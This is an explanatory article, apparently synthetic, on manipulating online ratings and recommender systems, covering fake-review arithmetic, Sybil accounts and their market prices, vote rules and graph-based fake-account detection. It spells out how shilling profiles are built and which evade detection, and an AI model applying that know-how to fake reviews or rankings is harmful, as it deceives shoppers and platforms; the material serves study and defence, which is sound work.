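# Manipulation of online ratings, rankings and recommendations: attack models and defences

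## How online systems combine user signals, and what counts as manipulating them

Online shops, review sites, forums, search engines and music services sort what they offer largely by what their users do. A shopper gives a kettle four stars, a reader upvotes a post, a listener adds a song to a playlist, or the owner of one web page links to another. Each of these acts is a signal, meaning anything a user supplies that the system counts. An aggregation rule combines many signals into one result, which the next visitor sees. A better result often brings money or attention, so some people manipulate the system by supplying signals that reflect no real opinion or experience in order to change the result. Computer scientists have studied this since about 2000, often as "shilling", after the shill who poses as a satisfied customer.

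### Signals and outputs

Signals are explicit when users state a view on purpose, as with a star rating, a review or a vote. They are implicit when the system infers a view from behaviour such as clicks, purchases, time on a page or links. The difference matters to an attacker. Burke, Mobasher and colleagues (2005), in *Identifying Attack Models for Secure Recommendation*, pointed out that browsing records don't clearly show dislike, because readers who give page A less attention than page B may just like B more. Someone who wants to fake browsing also has to send software through the site in a chosen pattern, which is more work than submitting a list of pages with scores, though Burke and colleagues thought it well within attackers' reach.

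A system can turn these signals into a score, a common ranking or a personal recommendation. A score is a number attached to one item, like the 4.3 stars beside a restaurant's name. A common ranking puts items in a single order that every visitor sees, like a forum's front page. A personal recommendation depends on who is looking. One output can feed another. If a shop sorts its products by average score, a false high rating can also move the product up the list.

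Personal recommendations often come from collaborative filtering, which recommends items that people with similar records liked. The user-based version compares Alice's past ratings with everybody else's, finds the people who have agreed with her most, and uses their ratings of a film she has not seen to predict hers. The item-based version compares films instead of people. If people who rated one film highly also tended to rate another highly, the system recommends the second to someone who liked the first. Both versions can output a predicted rating for a film Alice looks up, or a list of the films with the best predictions for her. In the user-based version, a stranger's rating affects Alice's predictions only if the stranger's record resembles hers, so an attacker has to invent a whole history to accompany the one rating meant to influence her. The full set of ratings or actions under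 one false account is called a fake profile.

### What it takes to move an average

The plain average is the simplest aggregation rule, and the cost of attacking it takes a few lines to work out. Suppose an item has m honest ratings with average a on a scale from one to five, and its seller wants the page to show an average of t. The honest ratings add up to ma. If the seller adds k fake ratings of five stars, the total becomes ma + 5k and the number of ratings m + k, so the new average is (ma + 5k)/(m + k). Setting this equal to t and solving for k gives

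k = m(t − a)/(5 − t).

With 40 honest ratings averaging 3.2 and a target of 4, k is 40 × 0.8/1, so the seller needs 32 fake five-star ratings. With 400 honest ratings at the same average, the seller needs 320. The number of fakes needed grows in proportion to the number of honest ratings, so items with few ratings are easy targets. A new product with five honest ratings averaging 3.2 needs only four fakes, which a seller could get from relatives.

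The number of fakes needed also depends on the target average. Each five-star fake raises the average by less as the average nears five, and taking the same 40 ratings to 4.5 would need 104 fakes. Lowering a well-rated item's average takes fewer fakes than raising a poorly rated item's. A rival needs 19 one-star fakes to lower an item with 40 ratings from 4.2 to 3.2, while a seller needs 50 five-star fakes to raise one from 3.2 to 4.2. Rounding also helps the attacker. On a site that shows averages to the nearest half star, 3.75 appears as 4, so an attacker needs 18 fakes instead of 32 to show four stars.

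Lam and Riedl (2004), in *Shilling Recommender Systems for Fun and Profit*, argued that new items are a particular concern because they have few ratings, which makes them easy to push, and often sell at a premium, which makes pushing them more profitable. Their experiments used ratings from MovieLens, a film recommendation site run by their group at the University of Minnesota. Under user-based collaborative filtering, a film's number of ratings strongly predicted how far 100 fake accounts raised its presence in users' recommendation lists, with obscure films gaining most. They found no such relation under item-based collaborative filtering, so having few ratings does not make an item easier to push under every algorithm. One long-term MovieLens user was convinced that people were shilling new films on the site, but Lam and Riedl looked hard and found no evidence of it.

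### Describing an attacker

Lam and Riedl sorted attacks by intent, targets, required knowledge, cost, dependence on a particular algorithm and ease of detection. Threat models from 2025 and 2026 still use much the same categories.

Most attackers want to push an item (raise its standing) or nuke one (lower it). Some may want to discredit the whole system, since users who get bad recommendations stop trusting the site and may go to a competitor. *DrunkAgent* (2025), a study of attacks on recommenders that run on language models, notes that push attacks get most of the attention in research because they are more profitable. Attacks on a chosen item may also do more harm in practice than general sabotage because they can go unnoticed while they bias what people see, according to *Spattack* (2025), a study of recommenders that learn without collecting everyone's data in one place.

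An attacker's aims can be more complicated than push or nuke. Burke and colleagues imagined an author who wants her book recommended and rival books in the same genre left out, and who gains little if they all appear together. They proposed giving each possible outcome a value to the attacker, weighting it by its probability, and measuring the attack's benefit as the change in the total. An attacker may also care who sees the item. Xie, Shao and Wu (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Poisoning*, separate attacks on all users from attacks on one group, such as women. Targeting a narrow audience also makes an attack easier to hide, because a heavy metal album looks odd in a devoted classical listener's recommendations.

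Recent work usually assumes that attackers cannot see the algorithm or its internal settings, but papers differ on how much else attackers can see. *IndirectAD* (2025) assumes that the attacker has some of the data from which the recommender learns, because Amazon and the games shop Steam have made parts of theirs public. *Spattack* treats access to all, or even much, of users' interaction data as often unrealistic, because such data tend to be sparse, scattered or private. *AlignPoison* (2026) lets the attacker send invented histories to the recommender and see its top suggestions. Burke and colleagues had already described a version of this, the probing attack, in which the attacker learns how the system works through a series of small trial attacks. Because frequent queries raise suspicion, many attackers in these studies practise on a surrogate model, a stand-in for the system they cannot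 inspect. An attack on a model that learns from users' records is called data poisoning. The attacker corrupts those records so that the model later gives the output the attacker wants.

An attack takes resources, usually including Sybil identities, which are many accounts that look independent but belong to one party. The attack size is the number of fake accounts as a share of the genuine ones, though usage varies. *Retrieval-Augmented Review Generation for Poisoning Recommender Systems* (2025) uses the term for the number of fake profiles, while *AlignPoison* divides the fake records by all records, fakes included. Counting only the people who rated the item in the example above, 32 fakes and 40 honest raters give an attack size of 80 percent by the first definition and 44 percent by *AlignPoison*'s. Across a whole site the share is far smaller. Lam and Riedl added between 25 and 100 fake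 accounts to 7,463 genuine ones, at most 1.3 percent. The attacker also has to get past obstacles such as CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that sites use to keep software out, and gather information about items and users.

A fake profile with many ratings has more influence because it overlaps with more real users, but it is also easier to detect. Lam and Riedl's fake accounts rated every film in the system, and they acknowledged that an operator looking for absurdly long rating records would easily catch them. The attacker in *Retrieval-Augmented Review Generation for Poisoning Recommender Systems* therefore uses few profiles, with few items in each.

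### Measuring what an attack achieved

Prediction shift is the average change that an attack causes in the predicted rating of the target item, the one whose standing the attacker wants to change. Where everybody sees the same average rating, prediction shift is the change in that average, which was 0.8 in the example of the 32 fakes. Hit ratio is the share of users whose list of top recommendations contains the target item.

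Changes in predicted ratings do not always match changes in hit ratio. On a five-point scale, raising a film's predicted rating from 2 to 3 leaves it far from anyone's list, while raising it from 4 to 5 probably puts it there, yet both count as a shift of one point. Lam and Riedl found that a small shift can also come with a large change in lists. Against the item-based algorithm, 100 crude fake accounts raised the predicted ratings of the target films by only 0.07 points on average, but the number of target films in a user's top 40 rose by 229 percent. They chose 40 because half of the recommendation searches on MovieLens ended within the first 40 films. Their measure counts target films per list, which for a single target with no ties is the hit ratio. The percentage makes the attack look stronger than it was, because the count rose from 0.24 films per list to about 0.8, out of 22 promoted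 films. For a site that shows lists, hit ratio is the better measure, provided the starting level is also reported.

### Where manipulation begins

Manipulation, as defined here, is sending a signal that reports no real opinion or experience, with the intention of changing the output. Consumer law has similar definitions. In Britain, *Fake reviews* (2025), guidance from the Competition and Markets Authority, defines a fake review as one that "purports to be, but is not, based on a person's genuine experience". The American rule on reviews, in force since October 2024, is narrower in one respect. According to Federal Trade Commission staff, it covers lies about what happened when a person used a product, but not a reviewer's false claim to like it. Under the definition used here, that claim is manipulation if the reviewer makes it to change the score.

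A seller who asks only happy customers for reviews is harder to classify. If 60 of 100 customers would give five stars and 40 would give two, the true average is 3.8. If a fifth of the happy customers post after an invitation and a twentieth of the others post unprompted, the page shows 12 fives and 2 twos, an average of 4.57. To raise 14 unsorted reviews averaging 3.8 to that level, the seller would need about 25 fake five-star reviews. Every review on the page is true, so no single review is manipulation, and a search for false reviews will find nothing. Regulators instead consider the reviews as a whole. Under the FTC's *Guides Concerning Use of Endorsements and Testimonials in Advertising* (2023), the practice may be unfair or deceptive if it makes the posted reviews substantially more positive than they would otherwise have been. Inviting all recent purchasers is acceptable, even if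 the seller says it hopes for praise. The CMA lists encouraging only satisfied customers as a form of cherry-picking.

When fans agree to vote for a song together, the votes of those who like it still report real opinions, but the votes of those who have never heard it are manipulation. One contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum thread *meta is it legitimate to ask people to upvote posts on this* drew the line at asking people to upvote something they would not otherwise have upvoted, which seems right. Platforms tend to be stricter because they can see the coordination but not the opinions. SAP's *Inauthentic Usage Policy*, which applies to the business-software company's community site, bans "coordinated voting" that manipulates anyone's standing.

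Baumann and Mendler-Dünner (2024), in *Algorithmic Collective Action in Recommender Systems*, studied a subtler version. Fans of a little-known artist add one of the artist's songs at chosen points in their existing playlists, so that a recommender that learns from playlists will suggest it more often. The fans are real people who like the artist, and they have a grievance because music recommenders concentrate exposure on a small fraction of artists. Baumann and Mendler-Dünner conclude that such strategies need not be adversarial. But the fans choose the song's position to influence the algorithm, not because they would otherwise arrange their music that way, so the strategy strictly meets the definition of manipulation. Both judgements can be correct, because the definition describes how a signal is produced and does not address whether it is objectionable.

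The same problem arises when someone rewrites a web page to rank better, because a search engine counts text much as a forum counts votes. In April 2004 the trade site Search Engine Roundtable, in *Web Spam (spamdexing) Taxonomy*, quoted Stanford researchers who counted as spam every action "intended to boost ranking, without improving the true value of a page". It asked whether a company putting a keyword in its page title would count as spamming. Under a literal reading, it would. Defining manipulation as false reporting gives a more sensible answer. A plumber who adds "plumber" to the title is telling the truth and so is not manipulating the ranking, but a plumber who adds a famous rival's name is manipulating it.

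A person with two accounts may vote sincerely with both. Each vote expresses a real opinion, but a vote count is meant to count people, and the second vote counts the same person again. If the voter means the opinion to count twice, this is small-scale manipulation. Owning a second account is not manipulation in itself, and SAP lets individuals keep more than one as long as they do not use them to evade restrictions or break the rules.

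Ordinary spam differs from rating manipulation because its sender needs people to read it. False ratings can succeed even if nobody reads them individually, because the aggregation rule still counts them. Bribing the operator for a better place in the ranking, which the CMA also treats as misleading, is a separate case because no user supplies a false signal.

Breaking into a system is easier to distinguish from manipulation. Lam and Riedl set aside password cracking, system hacking and denial-of-service attacks, which knock a site offline with traffic, and considered only attackers who add new users and ratings, as the site invites everyone to do. Burke and colleagues noted that this makes defence awkward. In most information systems, an unknown user who manages to change the system's behaviour has attacked it, but a recommender is designed to let unknown users change its behaviour, so its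 operator has to work out which of them are lying.

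## Fake identities and what they cost

If a site allows one rating per account, a seller who wants 32 false ratings needs 32 accounts. *The Sybil Attack* (Douceur, 2002) gave the name "Sybil" to false identities of this kind. The paper is about peer-to-peer networks, in which ordinary computers store files or do calculations for one another. These networks protect themselves from dishonest machines by giving the same job to several machines, but this fails if a single machine poses as all of them. An average rating has the same weakness, because it is only informative if the raters are different people.

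### Why a system cannot count its own members

Douceur distinguished an entity, a real machine or person, from an identity, the name it appears under. Without a trusted authority to match identities to entities, a system can accept an identity either after testing it directly or because identities it already trusts vouch for it. He showed that attackers can exploit both methods.

Two parties can prove they are separate only by doing something that one could not do alone. A system could therefore send every identity a puzzle that takes most of an ordinary computer's power to solve within a time limit. An attacker whose computer is ten times as powerful as the weakest honest one could then obtain ten identities. The system must also test everybody at the same moment, or the attacker can use one computer to solve puzzles in turn and collect any number of identities. CAPTCHAs have this flaw because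 each person meets one when signing up, so a cheat can solve them one after another. Solutions are also cheap to buy. *SoK*, a survey of defences by Alvisi, Clement and colleagues (2013), puts the cost of beating a CAPTCHA at a fraction of a cent.

Vouching fails once attackers have enough identities to meet the quota. If a newcomer needs ten members to vouch for it, ten dishonest members can admit any number of fakes, and so can a smaller group with enough computing power to pass the entry test ten times. Vouching can also fail when members test newcomers at different times. If 1,000 honest members do so, an attacker with one weak computer can present a different identity to each batch of ten and end up with 100 identities, each vouched for by ten honest members.

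A system without an authority can therefore ensure that identities are distinct only if all parties have nearly equal resources, the whole system tests everyone at once, and the number of vouchers required exceeds the number of dishonest parties. Douceur considered these conditions unrealistic in any large system. His proofs are only a few lines long, so the argument depends on that judgement. The judgement is hard to dispute for a public website, whose users differ in wealth and join whenever they like.

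An authority that issues identities solves this problem, and a system may rely on one without meaning to. Douceur's example was a storage network that identified each computer partly by its internet address, and so depended on the organisation that assigns addresses. Websites that send a code to a new user's phone similarly depend on telephone companies.

### What a verified account costs

Sellers of phone verifications use banks of SIM cards to receive verification codes, which they pass on to customers. *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (2025), a paper in *Science*, introduced an index that tracks their daily prices for more than 500 platforms in 197 countries. Jon Roozenbeek, a co-author of the paper, called the costs "absolutely trivial" in The Star's *Key barrier to online fraud can be bypassed for pennies, say researchers* (2025).

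The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* (December 2025) gives the averages for the year to July 2025.

| Where the number is registered | Average price | Platform (world average) | Average price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | $4.93 | WhatsApp | $1.02 |
| Australia | $3.24 | Telegram | $0.89 |
| United States | $0.26 | Amazon | $0.12 |
| United Kingdom | $0.10 | X, Instagram | $0.10 |
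| Russia | $0.08 | Meta, Shopify | $0.08 |

At Amazon's average price, verifying 32 accounts costs $3.84, but some purchases fail. When the Cambridge researchers tried to verify fake American Facebook accounts, they succeeded 21 percent of the time with one large provider and more than 90 percent with another. Much of the difference came from the type of number. Companies buy virtual numbers in bulk, and many platforms have learned to block them because they often carry data that identify them as virtual. Numbers on physical SIM cards are much harder to tell from an ordinary customer's. Even if four out of five purchases failed, the 32 verifications would cost about $19. These prices cover only the verification. An account that has to look like a regular customer's also needs a history, and small vendors sell existing accounts or build them up by hand.

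The differences between countries suggest that SIM card rules affect prices. The Cambridge researchers attribute the high prices in Japan and Australia to the cost of SIM cards and photo ID requirements. But attackers can often buy numbers wherever they are cheap, because most readers will not notice that a Facebook account posting about American elections was registered in Russia. WhatsApp and Telegram display phone numbers, so a foreign account stands out. In the 30 days before 61 national elections, prices rose by an average of 15 percent on WhatsApp and 12 percent on Telegram, while the researchers found no such link with elections on platforms like Facebook. Britain passed a law against SIM farms in April 2025. Russia banned registering accounts for third parties, and by September 2025 vendors had stopped offering Russian numbers, though some still operated from Russia with numbers from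 other countries.

### Why newcomers get a poor welcome

Accounts that are easy to create also let people abandon a bad reputation. *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) describes a woman who invented an eating disorder and an abusive boyfriend to win sympathy in an online support group. When members found her out, she moved to a group for survivors of sexual abuse, which banned her too, and then to another, where she claimed to be dying of AIDS.

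Friedman and Resnick modelled a community whose members are paired at random in each round and either cooperate or cheat. Two cooperators gain one point each, two cheats gain nothing, and a cheat who meets a cooperator gains two points while the cooperator loses one. Anyone can look up the record attached to a name. If names are permanent, members can sustain full cooperation by cheating anyone who misbehaved in the previous round, but if names are free, a cheat can take a new one and return with no record of cheating.

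The community could threaten to stop cooperating as soon as anyone cheats. That would deter selfish members, but one malicious person or one accidental mistake would then end cooperation for everybody. Alternatively, veterans can cheat newcomers part of the time, and newcomers can put up with it, so that a member with a good record loses something by changing names. Friedman and Resnick proved that in a large population with a small rate of mistakes, no stable pattern of behaviour does significantly better. If a tenth of the members leave each round, average payoffs fall from 1 to about 0.95. Over an average stay of ten rounds, each person loses about half a point out of ten.

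Friedman and Resnick pointed to similar dues in real markets. New sellers on eBay may have to accept lower prices, and when people traded cards for the game *Magic* online, a trader without a reputation had to mail a card first and trust the other to send theirs. A review site does much the same when it gives little weight to ratings from new accounts. Someone who needs 32 accounts then has to build up 32 histories, but the site also gets less information from its honest newcomers.

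Charging a fee for each name would let a community trust newcomers from the start, but people differ in what they can afford. In one of Friedman and Resnick's examples, a dollar is worth 0.01 points to a rich member and one point to a poor member. If cheating once gains a point, the fee must be at least $100 to deter rich members from cheating. That fee is worth 100 points to a poor member, but membership is worth only about ten, so honest poor people would not join.

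### Voting rules that extra accounts cannot exploit

A site could instead accept that it cannot count people and look for a voting rule under which a second account brings no advantage. Economists call such a rule false-name-proof. Conitzer (2007), in *Anonymity-Proof Voting Rules*, worked out every rule of this kind that also treats the options alike and never leaves a voter better off for not voting. With some fixed probability, such a rule picks an option at random. Otherwise it draws two options at random and chooses the one that every voter prefers, or tosses a coin between them if the voters disagree.

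The case of two options, A and B, that each have at least one vote shows why. One more vote for A must not lower A's chance of winning, or an A supporter would do better not to vote. It must not raise A's chance either, or an A supporter who had already voted would open a second account. So A's chance is the same whether it has one vote or a hundred, and the same holds for B. The rule must therefore treat a result of 100 to 1 like a result of 1 to 1, and if it favours neither option, it has to decide both by coin flip.

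Such a rule uses the voters' preferences only when they are unanimous. Suppose 101 people vote and each independently has a 99 percent chance of preferring A. They all agree only about 36 percent of the time. Otherwise the coin decides, so B wins almost a third of the time even though hardly anyone prefers it.

The result assumes that extra votes are free. *Optimal False-Name-Proof Voting Rules with Costly Voting* (Wagman and Conitzer, 2008) gives each extra vote a cost c, measured as a share of what the voter gains if the preferred option wins. When both options have votes, the best rule gives the leader a winning probability of one half, plus another c for each vote of its lead, up to certainty. If c is 0.15, a lead of 5 to 3 wins 80 percent of the time and a lead of four votes always wins. An extra vote raises the preferred option's chance of winning by at most c, so nobody profits from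 buying one. The lead needed for certainty stays fixed as the electorate grows, while typical leads get larger, so in large votes the rule almost always picks the majority's choice.

Low account prices weaken this result. If each voter stood to gain $100 and an extra account cost 12 cents, c would be 0.0012, and an option would need a lead of 417 votes to be sure of winning. The rule also fails if supporters share the cost of extra votes, since each benefits from every vote the group buys. Wagman and Conitzer found the best rule that resists such groups. Under that rule, when c is 0.15, an option leading 5 to 3 wins only 59 percent of the time. When c is 0.1 and between a third and two thirds of people favour A, the minority's choice wins at least 40 percent of the time in very large electorates.

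### Using friendships to find fake accounts

On a social network, an attacker can link fake accounts to each other freely, but a link to a genuine person requires that person's consent. Alvisi and colleagues explained why defenders concentrate on links between fake and genuine accounts by comparing how many of them an attacker needs to disguise the fakes in different ways. Fakes can copy the distribution of friend counts without any links to genuine users. One link is enough to keep the longest distance between any two members from more than doubling. Making the fake part of the network look well connected to the rest takes far more links.

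SybilRank, which Cao, Sirivianos and colleagues (2012), in *Aiding the Detection of Fake Accounts in Large Scale Social Online Services*, built for network operators, uses this. Its idea is a random walk, which starts at one account, moves to a randomly chosen friend, then to a friend of that friend, and so on. A short walk that starts at a genuine account will probably stay among genuine accounts, because few links lead to the fakes. SybilRank calculates the chance of ending up at each account by passing a quantity called trust along the links:

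1. Staff check some accounts by hand, and those that prove genuine become the seeds. They share all the trust equally at the start.
2. In each round, every account divides its trust equally among its friends and receives shares from them in return.
3. The process stops early, after a number of rounds proportional to the logarithm of the number of accounts.
4. SybilRank divides each account's trust by its number of friends and ranks the accounts by the result. Staff then inspect them from the bottom of the list upwards.

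Cao and colleagues illustrated this with a network in which a single link connects five genuine accounts to four fake ones. Two of the genuine accounts serve as seeds and begin with 324 units of trust each. The seed with two friends sends 162 units to each, and the seed with three sends 108 to each. After four rounds, the genuine accounts hold between 90 and 144 units and the fakes between 12 and 54.

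Dividing by the number of friends matters because, other things being equal, an account with more links receives more trust. Otherwise, popular fakes could rank above genuine people with few friends. In the example, the genuine accounts end with 30 to 48 units per link and the fakes with about 5 to 18. Stopping early matters just as much, because after more than 50 rounds the trust would have spread evenly, with 27 units per link for every account, genuine or fake.

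Cao and colleagues ran SybilRank on the friendship network of Tuenti, then Spain's largest social network, with 11 million users. Tuenti employed 14 people to review accounts that users had reported, and only about 5 percent of those accounts were fake. The 2,000 accounts that SybilRank ranked lowest were all fake. Higher in the ranking, the researchers inspected 100 random accounts from every 50,000. From these samples they estimated that almost all of the lowest 50,000 accounts and about 90 percent of the lowest 200,000 were fake. They calculated that staff could check those 200,000 in about 570 hours, while finding as many fakes through user reports would take about 10,300 hours.

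Above the lowest 200,000 accounts, the share of fakes dropped sharply, to about 50 percent and then to about 10 percent. Cao and colleagues attributed this to fakes that had befriended many real users. They knew roughly how many fakes SybilRank had missed but could not publish the figure for confidentiality reasons, so the test shows that the accounts it flagged were usually fake, but not what share of all fakes it found. Tuenti admitted people only by invitation, so every fake had at least one link to another account, and most of the fakes detected were sending spam. A shop whose customers do not befriend each other cannot use the method unless it ties their accounts to a social network.

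### When fake accounts make real friends

Social-graph defences usually assume that genuine users form one well-connected region. Alvisi and colleagues argued that these users form many close communities with few links between them. A defence that starts from one community can therefore mistake people in another for fakes. SybilLimit, an earlier defence based on random walks, avoided this problem by repeatedly removing accounts with fewer than five links. On data from Epinions, a product review site, that left only 5,624 of 26,588 accounts. Cao and colleagues instead placed seeds, the accounts from which trust spreads, in every community they found in Tuenti. Alvisi and colleagues found the results encouraging, but warned that a seed near the border with the fakes could pass them a lot of trust.

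The assumption that fakes have few genuine friends has held up less well. On the Chinese network RenRen, researchers found that 70 percent of the fake accounts they detected were linked only to genuine users. A fake like this receives trust from each of its genuine friends, so dividing by the number of friends no longer exposes it. Alvisi and colleagues simulated such an attack on a graph of Facebook users in New Orleans and measured how often each of five defences ranked a random genuine account above a random fake. Guessing would score 0.5, and the defences scored between 0.34 and 0.49. SybilRank was not among them, but one defence that also used short random walks and divided scores by the number of links scored 0.37.

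Fake accounts can gain links to real users by sending friend requests. *Thank You For Being A Friend* (Koll, Schwarzmaier and colleagues, 2017) uses a model, based on earlier measurements, in which a stranger's request succeeds 20 percent of the time if the two people have no friends in common and up to 70 percent of the time if they have several.

For RenRen, researchers suggested simpler checks, flagging accounts that had fewer than half of their friend requests accepted and whose friends hardly ever knew each other. These caught more than 98 percent of fakes and wrongly flagged fewer than 0.5 percent of genuine users. Alvisi and colleagues pointed out that fakes could evade both checks by befriending each other, but that this would make them easier for graph methods to find. For example, if strangers accept 10 percent of requests, a fake that sends them 100 gets 10 friends, and needs 80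 more requests accepted by other fakes to raise its acceptance rate to half.

Later systems combined the graph with signs of this kind, such as rejected requests. Koll and colleagues tested three of them against attackers who chose their targets more carefully, and found that each either missed many fakes or flagged many genuine users as fake.

### One account per person

Fake accounts may also be getting harder to recognise from what they write. Researchers at the University of Cambridge warn that generative AI lets bots adapt their messages to seem more human, and cite a network of 1,140 accounts on X that used the technology to hold automated conversations. Proof of personhood aims to show that each account belongs to a different person, if possible without revealing who that person is, so it does not rely on judging behaviour.

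Friedman and Resnick had already designed a version of this, called a once-in-a-lifetime identifier, and explained it with an envelope and carbon paper. Alice writes a new name on a letter, seals it in an envelope with a sheet of carbon paper and signs the outside. An intermediary checks her signature, confirms that she has not applied before, and signs the unopened envelope. The carbon paper copies the intermediary's signature onto the letter, which Alice can then show to anyone. The intermediary knows that she has a name but not what it is. Encryption can do the same online. Alice should wait a while before using the name, since the intermediary could otherwise match it to her by its timing.

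A newcomer with such a name no longer has to accept poor treatment at first, because everyone knows that a cheat cannot come back under another name. But the intermediary can enforce one name per person only if it can recognise each applicant. The scheme therefore hides people's identities from the community but still depends on the kind of authority that Douceur thought necessary.

Ford and Strauss (2008) proposed giving one online persona to each person who attends a "pseudonym party" in person, instead of checking documents. If all the parties took place at the same hour, nobody could attend two, which would meet Douceur's requirement to test everyone at once. It would also come close to his requirement of equal resources, since even a rich attacker can be in only one place at a time. The attacker could still pay other people to attend and hand over their personas, but would then need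 a real person for every account.

An in-person identity check would require honest users to travel too. Conitzer and Yokoo (2010) observed in *Using Mechanism Design to Prevent False-Name Manipulations* that organisations often want as many users as possible and so hesitate to adopt checks that discourage people from joining.

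## Fake rating profiles in collaborative filtering

A fake account needs a rating history to influence collaborative filtering, so attackers have to decide which items to rate besides the one they are targeting, and what ratings to give them. Researchers worked out most of the answers between 2002 and 2006, using film ratings and algorithms that compare users' records directly. Many current recommenders learn a model from the records instead, so much of this work is outdated, but later attacks build on it.

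### The two prediction formulas

The user-based method predicts how user u will rate item i by taking u's own average and adjusting it according to what similar users thought:

p(u,i) = r̄(u) + Σ w(u,v) · [r(v,i) − r̄(v)] / Σ |w(u,v)|

Here r(v,i) is the rating that user v gave to item i, r̄(v) is the average of v's ratings, and w(u,v) is the similarity between the two users. The sums run over u's neighbours, who are the k users most similar to u among those who have rated i. Subtracting each neighbour's average allows for people who rate everything highly. The similarity is usually the Pearson correlation, which measures whether two people's ratings rise and fall together on the items j that both have rated:

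w(u,v) = Σ [r(u,j) − r̄(u)] · [r(v,j) − r̄(v)] / √(Σ [r(u,j) − r̄(u)]² · Σ [r(v,j) − r̄(v)]²)

It runs from −1 for opposite tastes to 1 for perfect agreement.

An account that has rated only the target item has no effect here, because it has no ratings in common with anyone who has yet to rate the target. Even if the system chose it as a neighbour, its one rating would equal its average, so the difference in the formula would be zero. The textbook slides *Attacks on collaborative recommender systems* make the same point and conclude that attackers need profiles that will appear among many users' neighbours.

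The item-based method uses only u's own ratings and weights them by how similar the rated items are to i:

p(u,i) = Σ s(i,j) · r(u,j) / Σ s(i,j)

The sums run over the items most similar to i that u has rated. To find the similarity s(i,j), the system takes everyone who rated both items and subtracts each person's average from both ratings. Writing d(v,i) for the remainder, r(v,i) − r̄(v), the similarity is

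s(i,j) = Σ d(v,i) · d(v,j) / √(Σ d(v,i)² · Σ d(v,j)²)

Item-based collaborative filtering predicts a user's rating of an item by averaging that user's own ratings of similar items. An attacker's fake ratings can therefore affect the prediction only by changing which items look similar, and the prediction can't exceed the highest of the user's ratings in that average.

### How a fake profile changed Alice's prediction

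Burke and colleagues illustrated the user-based attack with a reader called Alice and an author called Eve, who wants Alice to see her book. Williams, Bhaumik and colleagues (2006), in *Evaluation of Profile Injection Attacks In Collaborative Recommender Systems*, put the example on a five-point scale. Alice has given four books 5, 2, 3 and 3. Seven genuine users and three of Eve's fakes have also rated books, and these are the ones whose ratings correlate positively with Alice's:

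| Profile | Correlation with Alice | Rating of Eve's book |
|---|---|---|
| Attack 1 | 1.00 | 5 |
| User 6 | 0.94 | 2 |
| Attack 3 | 0.93 | 5 |
| Attack 2 | 0.89 | 5 |
| User 2 | 0.76 | 2 |
| User 3 | 0.72 | 1 |
| User 4 | 0.21 | 1 |

Alice and User 6 have three rated books in common. Alice gave them 5, 2 and 3, and User 6 gave them 4, 3 and 3. Both average 3.33 on these books. Alice's ratings differ from that average by 1.67, −1.33 and −0.33, and User 6's by 0.67, −0.33 and −0.33. Multiplying the differences in pairs and adding the products gives 1.67. Dividing this by the denominator, 1.76, gives a correlation of 0.94.

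The example uses only the nearest neighbour and copies that neighbour's rating. Without the fake profiles, the nearest neighbour is User 6 and the predicted rating for Eve's book is 2, so the system would not recommend it. With them, the nearest neighbour is Attack 1 and the prediction is 5.

The full formula gives a smaller change, from 2.25 to 4.5. Alice's average is 3.25, User 6 rated Eve's book one point below their own average, and Attack 1 rated it 1.25 points above its own. With three neighbours, two of the fake profiles are among the top three and raise Alice's prediction from about 2.5 to about 3.9.

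Attack 1's perfect correlation with Alice is weak evidence of similarity, because they share only two rated books. Two pairs of ratings always give a correlation of exactly 1 or −1, unless either user gave both books the same rating. Practical systems correct for this. The system Lam and Riedl tested multiplied any similarity based on n shared items, with n below 50, by n/50, then ignored any similarity under 0.1. Attack 1 would score 0.04 and be ignored. User 6 would also be ignored, because real neighbours need far more shared items than a six-book example allows.

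Eve can lower the predicted rating of a rival's book in the same way. In a second version of the example, from Williams's 2006 thesis, *Profile Injection Attack Detection for Securing Collaborative Recommender Systems*, fake profiles that give the rival's book the lowest rating reduce Alice's predicted rating for it from 3 to 1.

The item-based method is harder to manipulate because an attacker writes a fake user's entire record but adds only a few ratings to an item's record. In Burke and colleagues' original example, fake profiles that copied genuine readers left Eve's book even less similar to the books Alice liked. They then designed fakes that gave Alice's favourites and Eve's book the same high ratings, and varied their ratings of the books Alice disliked. The similarity between Eve's book and Alice's favourite rose from −0.78 to 0.77. But this attack required Eve to know Alice's tastes,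 and she would need new fakes for every reader whose tastes differed.

### The classic models of a fake profile

Williams's thesis divides a fake profile into the target item, the selected items, the filler items and everything left unrated. Selected items are ones the attacker picks deliberately, usually to resemble the intended audience. Filler items are random choices that make up the rest of the record. The classic models differ in how they choose and rate these two groups. For an attacker who wants to push an item on a five-point scale, they are:

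| Model | Selected items | Filler items | What the attacker must know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | None | Ratings scattered around the average of the whole site | One number, the site's average rating |
| Average | None | Ratings scattered around each item's own average | The average of every filler item |
| Bandwagon | A few very popular items, all rated 5 | As in the random model | Which items are popular |
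| Segment | Items the intended audience likes, all rated 5 | All rated 1 | What that audience likes |

In all of them the target gets a 5.

The average model works because most people broadly agree about which films are good, so a profile that follows each film's average correlates with many real users' ratings. It requires more information than the random model, but sites often publish the averages, as MovieLens and the Internet Movie Database did.

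The bandwagon model works because a few items receive most of the ratings. Eve can rate current bestsellers without studying the site, and many genuine readers will have rated them too. Mobasher, Burke and colleagues (2005), in *Effective Attack Models for Shilling Item-Based Collaborative Filtering Systems*, considered the attack easy because anyone can look up which items are blockbusters. Williams used the five most-rated films in his data, among them *Star Wars* and *Titanic*, and used box-office records to check that an outsider would have picked similar ones.

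Earlier researchers also made fake profiles by copying genuine users' records and adding one rating for the target. These copies make very convincing neighbours, but an attacker needs access to the ratings database to create them, so researchers mainly used them to show that collaborative filtering could be unstable.

An attacker who wants to nuke an item can give it a 1 in the random and average models, but Williams found that a simpler "love/hate" profile worked better against the user-based method. It gives random fillers a 5 and the target a 1, and requires no knowledge of the rating data. It works well because the formula counts each rating relative to the profile's own average. With 50 fillers, that average is 4.92, so the rating of the target counts as 3.92 below average. In a random-model profile, whose average is about 3.6, the same rating counts as only 2.6 below. Williams also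 found that the random model beat the average model for nuking, while Lam and Riedl had found the opposite, so the ranking of these models depends partly on the details of the test.

### Lam and Riedl's experiment

Michael O'Mahony and colleagues had already shown that fake users could raise and lower predictions under the user-based method. Lam and Riedl asked whether a carefully tuned version of that method, or the item-based method, would better resist such attacks, and how much the attacks changed the lists users see.

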